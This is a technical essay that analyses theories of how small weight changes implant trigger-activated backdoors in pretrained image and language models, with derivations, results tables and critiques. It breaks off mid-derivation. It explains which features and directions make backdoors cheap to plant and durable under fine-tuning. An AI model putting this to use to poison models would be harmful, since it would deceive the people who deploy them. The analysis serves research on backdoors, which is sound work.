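# Theories of why small weight changes can implant hidden backdoors in pretrained models

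## What has to be explained

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves as its users expect. Work on backdoors in deep networks goes back to 2017, when many users were paying others to train their networks or downloading finished ones from public sites. Later work showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by slightly altering a finished network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The altered network performs about as well as before on ordinary inputs, and the backdoor often survives, at least in part, when an unsuspecting user trains the network further. Several theories offer reasons for this, though they do not all explain the same thing. They draw on the geometry of training, bounds on how much weight changes can affect a network,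 learning theory and cryptography.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes this function as $F_\Theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and $\Theta$ is the collection of adjustable numbers. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each class the network can choose. The network computes this output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. People usually include the biases when they say "weights".

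Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the known answers in a set of examples. The gradient of the loss contains one slope per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. After many thousands of steps, the loss is low and the slopes are close to zero.

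Training a network from scratch is expensive, so most users fine-tune a pretrained one, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples. A user might, for instance, take a language model trained on a large body of unlabelled text and fine-tune it to detect spam. Some users update every weight, while others retrain only the last few layers. This choice greatly affects whether a backdoor survives.

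### What a backdoor looks like

Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. One of its triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Without the square, average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

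The text example comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). The network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was a rare string of letters such as "cf". The network gave one review, which dismissed a film as lifeless, a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" in the middle of the sentence raised that probability to nearly 100%.

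The attack success rate of a backdoored network is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the planted output, and its clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In the small language models described in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

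Equal accuracy is a weak test because an average can hide gains on some inputs and losses on others. In the traffic-sign network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, therefore compare the original and backdoored networks input by input. One of their backdoored image classifiers scored 94.79% on clean images, against 94.72% for the original, but the correlation between which images each network got right was only 0.739. If each image counts as either right or wrong, the networks differed on roughly one image in forty. This input-by-input agreement is called clean-input consistency, and a theory can predict equal accuracy without predicting consistency.

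### Altering a finished network

Gu and colleagues planted their traffic-sign backdoor by mixing mislabelled images containing the trigger into the training set. In their scenario, the user specifies the architecture, receives a set of weights and checks the accuracy. There is no earlier, clean version of that network, so the size of the weight change is undefined.

The question makes sense once the attacker starts from a finished network with weights $\theta$ and turns it into one with weights $\theta'$. The weight perturbation is then the difference

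$$\delta = \theta' - \theta .$$

Khilar performs the same subtraction, matrix by matrix, to compare a suspect network with a trusted reference. Most of the difference may come from an ordinary task that the suspect network has since learned, and any backdoor is somewhere in the rest.

The idea of altering a finished network predates 2020, although some papers from that year present it as new. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) searched for changes to a pretrained network's weights that would make it accept chosen impostors while keeping its accuracy on everyone else about the same. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) took the approach further and changed parameters directly, with no poisoned training data. The early work did not limit how far the weights could move from their original values.

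### The margin and the Hessian

Most of the theories use one of two quantities to connect a change in weights with a change in behaviour. The margin concerns a single input. Before a network produces probabilities it computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit wins. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, define the margin of an input $x$ with true class $t$ as

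$$\gamma(x;\theta) = h(x;\theta)_t - \max_{i \neq t} h(x;\theta)_i ,$$

where $h(x;\theta)_i$ is the logit of class $i$. In words, it is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. If a hostile review gets a logit of 3 for "negative" and 1 for "positive", the margin is 2, and a weight perturbation has to shift the difference between the two logits by more than 2 before the verdict flips. A negative margin means a wrong answer. A backdoor in a review classifier thus asks something rather particular of one weight perturbation: it must push the margins of triggered hostile reviews below zero and leave the margins of nearly all clean reviews above it.

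The Hessian concerns the loss over a whole dataset. It is the matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column for every weight, and it describes how the loss curves around the current weights. At the end of training the gradient is close to zero (Zhang and colleagues assume that it is exactly zero), so the slopes no longer tell one direction of movement from another and curvature takes over. For a small weight perturbation $\delta$,

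$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean data and $H$ its Hessian. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along its principal directions. Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and another an eigenvalue of 0.01. A step of length 0.1 along the former raises the clean loss by 0.5. The same step along the latter raises it by 0.00005, which no ordinary check of performance would notice. A direction with such a tiny eigenvalue is a flat direction. The formula is an approximation and holds only near $\theta$, which is one reason why the size of the weight perturbation matters to the theory at all.

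### The observation of 2020

The founding observation belongs to Garg, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Siddhant Garg is not the Garg of the traffic signs). They started from the well-known fact that tiny changes to an input can make a network err, and asked whether something similar holds for its weights. Let $M$ be a trained classifier and $M'$ an altered one, let $x+T$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and let $y_T$ be the label that the attacker wants. Is there an $M'$ such that

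$$M'(x) = M(x), \qquad M'(x+T) = y_T, \qquad \max_i |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \epsilon \; ?$$

The first condition preserves predictions on clean inputs, the second adds the backdoor, and the third limits the change in each weight to $\epsilon$.

The experiments covered text and images. The three text datasets were MR (film reviews, positive or negative), SUBJ (subjective or objective sentences) and MPQA (the polarity of opinions). For each text dataset, the experiments used a word-CNN, which slides small filters over short runs of words, and a word-LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running state. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the networks were ResNets, a common image-recognition design, with 20, 32 and 56 layers. The table gives results at a bound of 0.01 for text and 0.005 for images. All figures except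 the bound are percentages, and the last two columns give the weight perturbation relative to the original weights.

| Network and data | Bound per weight | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Change, maximum norm | Change, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word-CNN, MR | 0.01 | 79.96 | 75.77 | 92.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| word-CNN, SUBJ | 0.01 | 88.01 | 88.49 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
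| word-CNN, MPQA | 0.01 | 88.23 | 86.64 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| word-LSTM, MR | 0.01 | 80.78 | 77.60 | 99.15 | 0.33 | 2.34 |
| word-LSTM, SUBJ | 0.01 | 86.06 | 86.26 | 97.98 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| word-LSTM, MPQA | 0.01 | 88.83 | 86.54 | 100 | 0.33 | 2.40 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 91.48 | 87.27 | 90.62 | 0.23 | 4.20 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 92.34 | 90.43 | 99.42 | 0.27 | 4.80 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 93.27 | 91.95 | 99.92 | 0.22 | 5.65 |

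The most striking row is ResNet-56, where no weight moved by more than 0.005 and the model gave the planted label to 99.92% of triggered images. Chance would give about 10% with ten classes and about 50% on the two-class text tasks.

The attack succeeds less often when the altered weights must stay closer to the originals. For the word-CNN on film reviews, a bound of 0.001 on the change to each weight gave an attack success rate of 52%, which amounts to no backdoor. The rate was 72% at a bound of 0.005, 92% at 0.01 and 100% at 0.1. For the image networks, the success rate at a bound of 0.002 rose with depth, from 18% for ResNet-20 to 37% for ResNet-32 and 75% for ResNet-56. These three networks belong to one family, and a deeper network also has more weights that can each change by the full bound, so the results are not enough to conclude that bigger networks are easier to alter.

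Backdoored models lost more accuracy on clean inputs when the bound on weight changes was tighter. The word-CNN's accuracy on clean film reviews fell from 79.96% to 72.76% at a bound of 0.005, but only to 78.87% at 0.1. ResNet-56 lost 1.32 points at a bound of 0.005, or about 130 extra errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and nearly 4 points at 0.002. Garg and colleagues suspect that under a tight bound the altered weights end up where the backdoor works best, and that a looser bound allows weights that work well for both tasks. They report one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

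The experiments also show less than the stated problem requires. The condition $M'(x) = M(x)$ requires the same prediction on every clean input, but the tables report accuracy, which shows only that the altered models were about as accurate as the originals. On SUBJ, the altered word-CNN scored slightly higher than the original. A higher score helps an attacker avoid suspicion, but it also proves that the two networks disagreed on some clean sentences.

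### How small is small?

A norm is a way of measuring the size of a long list of numbers, and the verdict "small" depends on which one is in use. Evans and Tanner string the changes to all the weights into a single vector and take its norm. Garg and colleagues do the same and then divide by the norm of the original weights:

$$\%\Delta\ell_p = \frac{\|\theta' - \theta\|_p}{\|\theta\|_p} \times 100 .$$

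For $p=\infty$ this is the maximum norm, the largest absolute value in the list. For $p=2$ it is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which extends ordinary distance to many dimensions. For $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute values.

In the ResNet-56 run, the weight perturbation was 0.22% in the maximum norm, 5.65% in the Euclidean norm and 7.54% in the sum of absolute values. The maximum norm gives a much lower figure because it divides the largest change by the largest weight in the whole network, which was far larger than average. No weight changed by more than 0.005. If a change of that size is 0.22% of the largest weight, the largest weight is about 2.3. The 7.54% is the average change divided by the average size of a weight, so the average size was at most about 0.07, and the 0.005 limit was at least 7.5% of it. Quoting only the 0.22% therefore makes the change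 sound much smaller than it was for most of the network.

The word-CNN on film reviews shows the opposite pattern. Its weights changed by 0.32% in the maximum norm and 0.16% in the sum of absolute values, so the average weight barely moved. The change was small by all three measures.

The claim that the bound kept the alteration small also needs caution. When Garg and colleagues altered ResNet-56 without a bound, the maximum-norm change was 3.09%, fourteen times as large as with the bound, but the Euclidean change was 13.02%, only 2.3 times as large. Zhang and colleagues later found that tuning a clean network to add a backdoor nearly always produces a network close to the original, even without a bound. A theory of why backdoors lie "near" a trained network has to specify which norm it uses, because a result in one norm does not automatically hold in another. For example, if each weight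 can change by at most 0.005, the Euclidean distance can reach 0.005 times the square root of the number of weights, which is 5 for a network with a million weights and over 800 for one with thirty billion.

These were also small networks, each built for one task. The word-LSTM had a single layer with 150 hidden units, and the ResNets classified images into ten categories. The language models that people now download and adapt are much larger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work with coding models of up to 30 billion parameters. The 2020 experiments do not establish whether changing the weights of such a model by a few per cent would be enough to implant a backdoor, or whether a much smaller change would be.

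### Three facts

The observation of 2020 and the work around it leave three facts to explain.

One fact to explain is that at least one weight setting close to the trained network's contains the backdoor. This is not obvious, because the network uses the same weights for clean and triggered inputs, and training has already adjusted them to the clean ones.

A theory must also explain why backdoors are invisible on clean inputs. This invisibility ranges, as described above, from equal average accuracy to agreement on every input. Another check is whether the planted behaviour ever appears without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues looked for it in 100 clean test cases at each stage of reinforcement learning, a later round of training by reward, and never found it, but 100 cases are too few to rule out a rate of one or two per cent.

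The remaining fact to explain is that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, though sometimes only in weakened form. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, while a network that had never been backdoored fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor still had an effect, but a weaker one than on the US signs, even though the retraining had changed only the last layers. Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and in their most durable case the trigger still flipped the model's classification of 100% of negative reviews. When they raised the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the figure fell to 65%. Zhan and colleagues saw much larger drops in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, where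 attack success fell from 100% when the backdoor was inserted to 8%, 20% and 7% after 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. A theory of survival has to explain these weaker results as well as the 100%, and ideally it should predict which outcome to expect.

One theory may not explain all three facts, since they don't always occur together. The US traffic-sign backdoor barely affected average accuracy, even though there was no clean original for the network's weights to be close to. The backdoors in the coding models worked perfectly at first and then mostly disappeared. The theoretical arguments can also address some of the facts without the others. A bound on the smallest weight change that can flip one prediction bears on whether a small enough change exists, but not on what happens to other inputs or where later training will take the weights. A proof that no efficient test can expose a backdoor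 may concern a network built with the backdoor from the start, in which case it doesn't show whether a slight change to an existing network would have worked as well.

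## The loss-landscape account: a backdoored solution lies beside the clean one

An attacker who alters a trained network wants a low loss on clean inputs, just as the people who trained it did. Their aims differ only on triggered inputs. Zhang and colleagues use this overlap to explain why a backdoored network lies near the clean one. The clean weights already minimise most of the attacker's loss, and adding a small extra term to a loss usually moves its minimum only a short way. They also claim that an optimiser starting from the clean weights finds this nearby minimum before any distant one and then stays there.

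### Deriving the shift

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean dataset and $\mathcal{D}^*$ a set of triggered inputs with the planted label. The ratio of their sizes is $\eta = |\mathcal{D}^*|/|\mathcal{D}|$, so 100 triggered examples beside 10,000 clean ones give $\eta = 0.01$. The average loss over all the examples is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}^*;\theta) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\theta) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^*;\theta)}{1+\eta}.$$

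The original weights $\theta$ minimise the clean loss, so the clean gradient is zero there. Let $\theta+\delta$ be a minimum of the combined loss. At that point the clean and backdoor gradients must cancel:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D};\theta+\delta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^*;\theta+\delta) = 0 .$$

Zhang and colleagues replace each gradient with the leading term of its Taylor expansion, an approximation that improves as $\delta$ shrinks. The clean gradient is zero at $\theta$ and changes at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, so at the new point it is about $H\delta$. The backdoor gradient is about $g^*$, its value at $\theta$. Hence $H\delta + \eta g^* \approx 0$, and

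$$\delta \approx -\eta H^{-1} g^* .$$

The vector $-g^*$ points in the direction that lowers the backdoor loss fastest. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ divides its component along each principal direction of the Hessian by the curvature in that direction. So for components of equal size, the weights move further in directions where the clean loss is flatter.

Putting this shift back into the two losses gives its cost on clean data and its gain on triggered data:

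$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \approx \tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta = \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{*\top}H^{-1}g^*, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} \approx \delta^\top g^* = -\eta\, g^{*\top}H^{-1}g^* .$$

The drop in backdoor loss grows with $\eta$ and the rise in clean loss with $\eta^2$, so the rise is only $\eta/2$ times the drop. At $\eta = 0.01$, lowering the backdoor loss by 1 raises the clean loss by 0.005. This asymmetry is central to the account, and it arises because the clean loss has no slope at its minimum, while the backdoor loss still has one there. A small step in any direction therefore raises the clean loss only slightly, but this step lowers the backdoor loss substantially. To this order of approximation, $-\eta H^{-1}g^*$ also raises the clean loss less than any other shift that lowers the backdoor loss by the same amount.

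To bound the size of the shift, Zhang and colleagues assume that the backdoor works once its loss has fallen by some amount $\Delta$. That requires $\eta_0 = \Delta/(g^{*\top}H^{-1}g^*)$, and the resulting shift has length

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \frac{\Delta}{\|g^*\|\cos\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $g^*$ and $H^{-1}g^*$. Since this shift works, the smallest working shift is no longer than this.

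### A network with two weights

In this example, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, so the clean loss is a hundred times as curved along the first weight as along the second. The vector $g^*$ has length 1, and the backdoor requires a loss drop of 0.5. The table gives the formulas' values for four directions of $g^*$.

| Direction of $g^*$ | $g^*$ | Ratio $\eta_0$ | Shift $\delta$ | Length of shift | Rise in clean loss |
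|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep axis | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Flat axis | (0, 1) | 0.005 | (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.00125 |
| Halfway between | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.0099 | (−0.007, −0.700) | 0.70 | 0.0025 |
| Mostly steep | (0.995, 0.0995) | 0.25 | (−0.25, −2.51) | 2.53 | 0.063 |

The shift has length 0.5 along either axis, but it raises the clean loss a hundred times as much along the steep axis as along the flat one. Curvature here affects the increase in clean loss but not the length of the shift. Zhang and colleagues conflate the two when they say that the shift is short if $g^*$ lies close to the flattest principal direction. By their own bound, the shift would be equally short if $g^*$ lay close to any other principal direction. They need the flattest one to keep the clean loss low.

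The "mostly steep" row shows a weakness in the bound. Its shift is five times as long as the ones along the axes, because moving a long way in the flat direction lowers the backdoor loss with the least increase in clean loss. The more the curvatures differ, the longer the shift can become. If the steepest direction were a million times as curved as the flattest, the bound could reach about 500 times its best value. So the proposition on its own proves that the shift is small only when $g^*$ is large and suitably aligned.

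The example also suggests why the 2020 networks of Garg and colleagues lost more clean accuracy under a tighter limit on each weight's movement. If neither weight can move by more than 0.5 under the "halfway" gradient, the flat weight stops at −0.5, so the steep weight has to move by −0.21 to achieve the same drop. The clean loss then rises by 0.023, about nine times as much as without the limit. A tight limit may therefore force the shift into steep directions. Accuracy figures can't establish whether this happened in the 2020 networks, but measuring how much of each shift lay in high-curvature directions would.

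### Features that clean data rarely use

Zhang and colleagues show when $g^*$ points in a flat direction by working through logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature and no hidden layers. It assigns a label $y$, which is 1 or −1, the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The trigger adds a fixed pattern $v$ to an input of class −1, and the planted label is 1. The clean Hessian and the backdoor gradient are

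$$H = \operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(\theta^\top x)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top x)\,xx^\top\big], \qquad g^* = -\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^*}\big[\sigma(-\theta^\top(x+v))\,(x+v)\big].$$

By the expression for $H$, the curvature along one weight is the average of its feature's squared value times a factor of at most 1/4. Suppose each feature is 1 if a film review contains a particular word and 0 if it doesn't. The curvature is then at most 0.125 for a word in half of all reviews, and at most 0.000025 for a word in one review out of 10,000. A large change to the rare word's weight raises the clean loss very little, because 9,999 reviews out of 10,000 get the same score as before. Rare letter strings like Kurita and colleagues' "cf" fit this description. For images, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blank corner.

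Their term "low-variance features" is slightly too loose, because the Hessian depends on the average square of a feature, which equals its variance plus the square of its mean. A pixel that is pure white in every clean image has zero variance, yet changing its weight shifts the score of every image. If the model also has a bias, an equal and opposite change to the bias cancels that shift, so the two changes together form a flat direction. The account requires a combination of weight changes that has almost no effect on clean inputs but a strong effect on triggered ones.

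Their other condition is that $g^*$ is large, which they tie to the strength of the trigger pattern. However, the expression for $g^*$ adds the pattern to the ordinary input $x$. If the pattern is weak, $g^*$ points mostly along features that clean inputs use, and moving the weights in that direction sharply raises the clean loss.

In a deep network no weight belongs to a single pixel or word, but an identity in *TPV* (2025) extends the argument. For squared loss, with $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output on clean input $x_i$ and $J_i$ the list of slopes of that output with respect to every weight,

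$$H = \operatorname{mean}_i\big[J_i^\top J_i\big] + R ,$$

where $R$ contains second derivatives multiplied by the network's remaining errors. Near the end of training the errors are small, so $R$ is small too, provided the second derivatives stay bounded. The clean-loss cost $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ is then about half the average of $(J_i\delta)^2$, and $J_i\delta$ is approximately the change in the output on input $x_i$. Since squares cannot cancel, a shift with a tiny cost must leave the outputs on most clean inputs nearly unchanged. This gets closer to clean-input consistency than equal accuracy does, though an average can still hide a large change on a few inputs.

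Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct class, and for this loss the link is weaker. For a linear classifier whose logits change by $\epsilon_i$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the clean loss rises by about

$$\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac14\sum_{i,j} p_i p_j(\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j)^2\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability of class $i$. Suppose that the gap between two logits changes by 1. If the classifier was undecided, its loss rises by 0.125. If it gave one class 99%, the loss rises by only 0.005. A confident network can therefore change its logits noticeably while its clean loss barely registers the change.

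*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about clean data without using a Hessian. It derives bounds on the errors that two-class models make on clean and triggered inputs after training on a mixture of both, where the trigger is again a fixed vector added to the input. For a trigger of given length, the most effective direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest. If the clean data fill only a subspace of the possible inputs, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough. The theorems assume that the density keeps falling with distance from each class's mean, which is true of a Gaussian but not of data in several clusters. They support the idea that the layout of clean data determines how easily a model can learn a backdoor, but they do not show that the backdoored weights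 lie near the clean ones, because the bounds apply to errors and not to the distance between weight settings.

### Why training would stop at the nearby solution

A nearby backdoored minimum could exist without training ever reaching it. Zhang and colleagues use two existing results about stochastic gradient descent to argue that training does reach it. This standard training method estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

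*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) reports that, as image classifiers trained, the distance between their current and starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper compares training to a particle wandering over random hills. The particle must cross higher barriers to get further, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. Zhang and colleagues infer from the logarithmic growth that the time to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance from the starting weights, so the optimiser should find the nearby solution long before any other.

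Hoffer and colleagues measured the logarithmic law in runs that began from random weights, during the early phase with a high learning rate. Backdoor training starts from an already trained network, whose gradient on clean data is near zero. The law may hold there too, but they did not test this.

The other borrowed result concerns leaving a minimum. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, adapt a physical theory of how random motion carries a particle out of a valley. In training, the random motion comes from the choice of batches. Near a minimum its covariance is roughly the Hessian divided by the batch size, so the weights jitter less in flatter directions. The mean time to escape is

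$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|H_b|}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\alpha}\left(\frac{s}{H_a}+\frac{1-s}{|H_b|}\right)\right],$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\Delta L$ the height of the barrier. $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the curvatures along the escape route at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

Because the escape time grows exponentially, an optimiser takes far longer to leave a flatter minimum. With a batch of 32, a learning rate of 0.1, a barrier of 0.01, $s = 0.5$ and both curvatures equal to 1, the exponent is 6.4. If the minimum is ten times flatter, the exponent rises to 35.2 and the escape takes about three trillion times as long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an optimiser in a flat backdoored minimum will practically never leave it. Xie and colleagues confirmed the exponential dependence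 in small experiments, using a ten-dimensional test function and networks such as one with two layers of ten units, trained on four modest datasets.

Zhang and colleagues' use of the formula has gaps. They argue that modern training has a large ratio of batch size to learning rate and also tends to find flat minima. Xie and colleagues use the same equation to conclude nearly the opposite, that a large ratio traps training near sharp minima and makes flat ones hard to find. In a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues cite Keskar and colleagues for the tendency towards flat minima, but Hoffer and colleagues summarise that work as linking large batches to sharp minima. The argument doesn't need the claim about flatness, because a large ratio keeps training in any minimum for longer. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, also cites evidence that small-batch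 runs end 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch runs.

The barrier height is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues say that the barrier tends to be large because the weight perturbation successfully implants the backdoor, and they write $\Delta\mathcal{L}^*$ both for the barrier and for the drop in backdoor loss. A large drop on triggered inputs does not imply a high barrier around the new minimum of the combined loss, in which the backdoor term has only the small weight $\eta$. Xie and colleagues also leave out directions with zero curvature because, they argue, the weights hardly diffuse along them. The backdoor should raise the clean loss least in those directions, so the escape formula is least informative about the directions most important to the account. A simpler explanation may be enough. Training that starts next to a suitable minimum and goes downhill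 will usually end in it, whether or not it could escape later.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum of the clean loss. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reports that training stops at points where the gradient is small but not zero and some eigenvalues of the Hessian are slightly negative. With a leftover clean gradient $g$, the formula becomes $\delta \approx -H^{-1}(g+\eta g^*)$, so part of the shift is unfinished clean training. In a direction with curvature 0.01, a leftover slope of 0.001 moves the weights by 0.1, a fifth of the shift in the two-weight example. Researchers can remove this part by continuing clean training in a control network for the same number of steps and comparing the two shifts. Negative curvature is a more serious problem, because the formula then leads to a point that is not a minimum.

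The formula also needs $H^{-1}$, which does not exist if any eigenvalue of $H$ is zero. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) explains that the Hessian of a deep network has some eigenvalues of exactly zero at the weights that fit the true function. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), most measured eigenvalues were close to zero and several were large and positive.

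Some of these flat directions are useless for a backdoor. In many networks, as Hoffer and colleagues note, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the loss. The network's outputs stay the same on every input, triggered or clean, so the backdoor loss is flat in this direction too. The gradient $g^*$ therefore has no component there, and the missing inverse does not matter. The formula breaks down where the clean loss is flat and the backdoor loss is not, which is also the case that most favours the intuition behind the account. For example, logistic regression can raise the weight of a pixel that is zero in every clean image without increasing the clean loss. The backdoor loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so the combined loss may have no minimum at any finite distance.

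Several works, some older than Zhang and colleagues' paper, deal with degenerate Hessians, mostly for purposes other than backdoors. The same inverse-Hessian calculation underlies influence functions, which estimate how trained weights would move if one training example counted for more or less. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) holds the zero-curvature directions fixed and applies the formula to the rest. This makes the mathematics valid, but for a backdoor it rules out the movements that raise clean loss least. Another fix adds a small positive number to every eigenvalue, which mildly penalizes movement in all directions. In the two-weight example, if the curvature in the flat direction were zero, adding 0.001 would give a shift of the same length, 0.5, with no rise in clean loss.

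*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) treats the clean loss as a valley with a connected floor of minima, rather than an isolated minimum, and with sides that rise quadratically. This strengthens the case that a backdoor can be added without any clean cost, because the optimiser can follow the floor towards lower backdoor loss. But it weakens the case that the backdoored solution is nearby, because the curvature at the starting point doesn't determine how far the optimiser must go. The flat floor also matters for whether the backdoor survives further training, since, according to *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018), gradient descent corrects a small disturbance only in the directions that are not flat.

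*Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) deals with backdoored language models and avoids the inverse. It takes the expected squared change in each weight to be proportional to that weight's curvature on the attacker's data. This relies on assuming a diagonal Hessian, meaning that changes to different weights never interact in their effect on the loss, which is implausible for a network with many layers.

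The Taylor expansion is the weakest step in the argument, because a backdoor has to reverse the network's output completely. The hostile review that Kurita and colleagues' network rated 0.10% likely to be positive has a loss of about 6.9 under the planted label "positive". A straight-line extrapolation predicts that the loss will be almost zero once the logit gap has moved by 6.9, but the probability of "positive" is then only 50%. Reaching 99% takes a movement of 11.5. Even in logistic regression, then, the formula would understate the required shift by 40%, and a shift 1.67 times as long raises the clean loss 2.8 times as much. Deep networks depart further from the formula, because $g^*$ and $H$ both change as the weights move. The error terms in Zhang and colleagues' proposition vanish only as the shift approaches zero, but a working backdoor needs a fixed drop in loss.

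*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) provides some evidence on how large the error can be. It compared the weight changes predicted by the inverse-Hessian formula with those from actual retraining, after adding 0.001 to the singular Hessian to make it invertible. The predictions deviated substantially more from the retrained weights for networks trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, than for networks trained with it. These tests concerned the influence of ordinary training examples, which is less demanding than reversing the output on every triggered input.

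### Predictions and possible refutations

The easiest prediction of the quadratic approximation to test is the rise in clean loss. While shifts stay small, doubling $\eta$ should double the shift and quadruple that rise. The shift should also line up with $-H^{-1}g^*$, which researchers can compute for a small network, with some damping, before they add any backdoor. A working backdoor that barely raised clean loss, but whose shift lay mainly in steep directions, would contradict the account.

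The account also predicts that the Hessian on clean data stays about the same, because a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectures that suitable clean fine-tuning can take a backdoored model to a smoother minimum of the clean loss. This would be consistent with the account if the clean loss was equally sharp before the attacker altered the model. If the alteration itself made the clean loss sharper, the quadratic approximation would be too crude for backdoors. Measuring the clean Hessian of the same network before and after the alteration would distinguish these cases, as would measuring the clean loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss should rise gently all the way, and a high ridge would show that the two sets of weights do not share a basin.

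If the condition on features is correct, then for backdoor gradients of equal size, a trigger built from features that clean inputs use heavily should raise clean loss more than one built from features they rarely use. Equal increases would be evidence against the condition. In a very large network, however, a flat direction may exist for almost any trigger, and the condition could then be correct without predicting any visible difference between triggers.

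Varying the batch size and learning rate would test the claim about training. If the weights stay near the clean network because escaping its minimum takes too long, smaller batches and higher learning rates should eventually send some runs to distant solutions, and far more often when the minimum is sharp. If runs stay close at every setting that still trains the network properly, long escape times do not explain why they stay.

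## The margin account: how small a weight change can alter an output

The loss-landscape account relies on a Taylor expansion, which is least reliable for changes as large as a backdoor requires. Evans and Tanner avoid the expansion by fixing the new output and finding the smallest weight change that produces it. They assume nothing about how the network was trained, so their results hold whether or not its weights minimise a loss.

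### The smallest change to one layer

Suppose that only one layer may change. The layers before it turn each input into a list of numbers, its features. Let $R$ be the matrix of these features, with one column per input, $W$ the weight matrix of the chosen layer, and $D$ the function that the rest of the network computes. The logits are then

$$Y = D(WR).$$

To get different logits $\tilde Y$, one can run the later layers backwards and find what the chosen layer would have to put out. This requires $D$ to be invertible near the current values. The necessary shift in the layer's output is

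$$S = D^{-1}(\tilde Y) - D^{-1}(Y),$$

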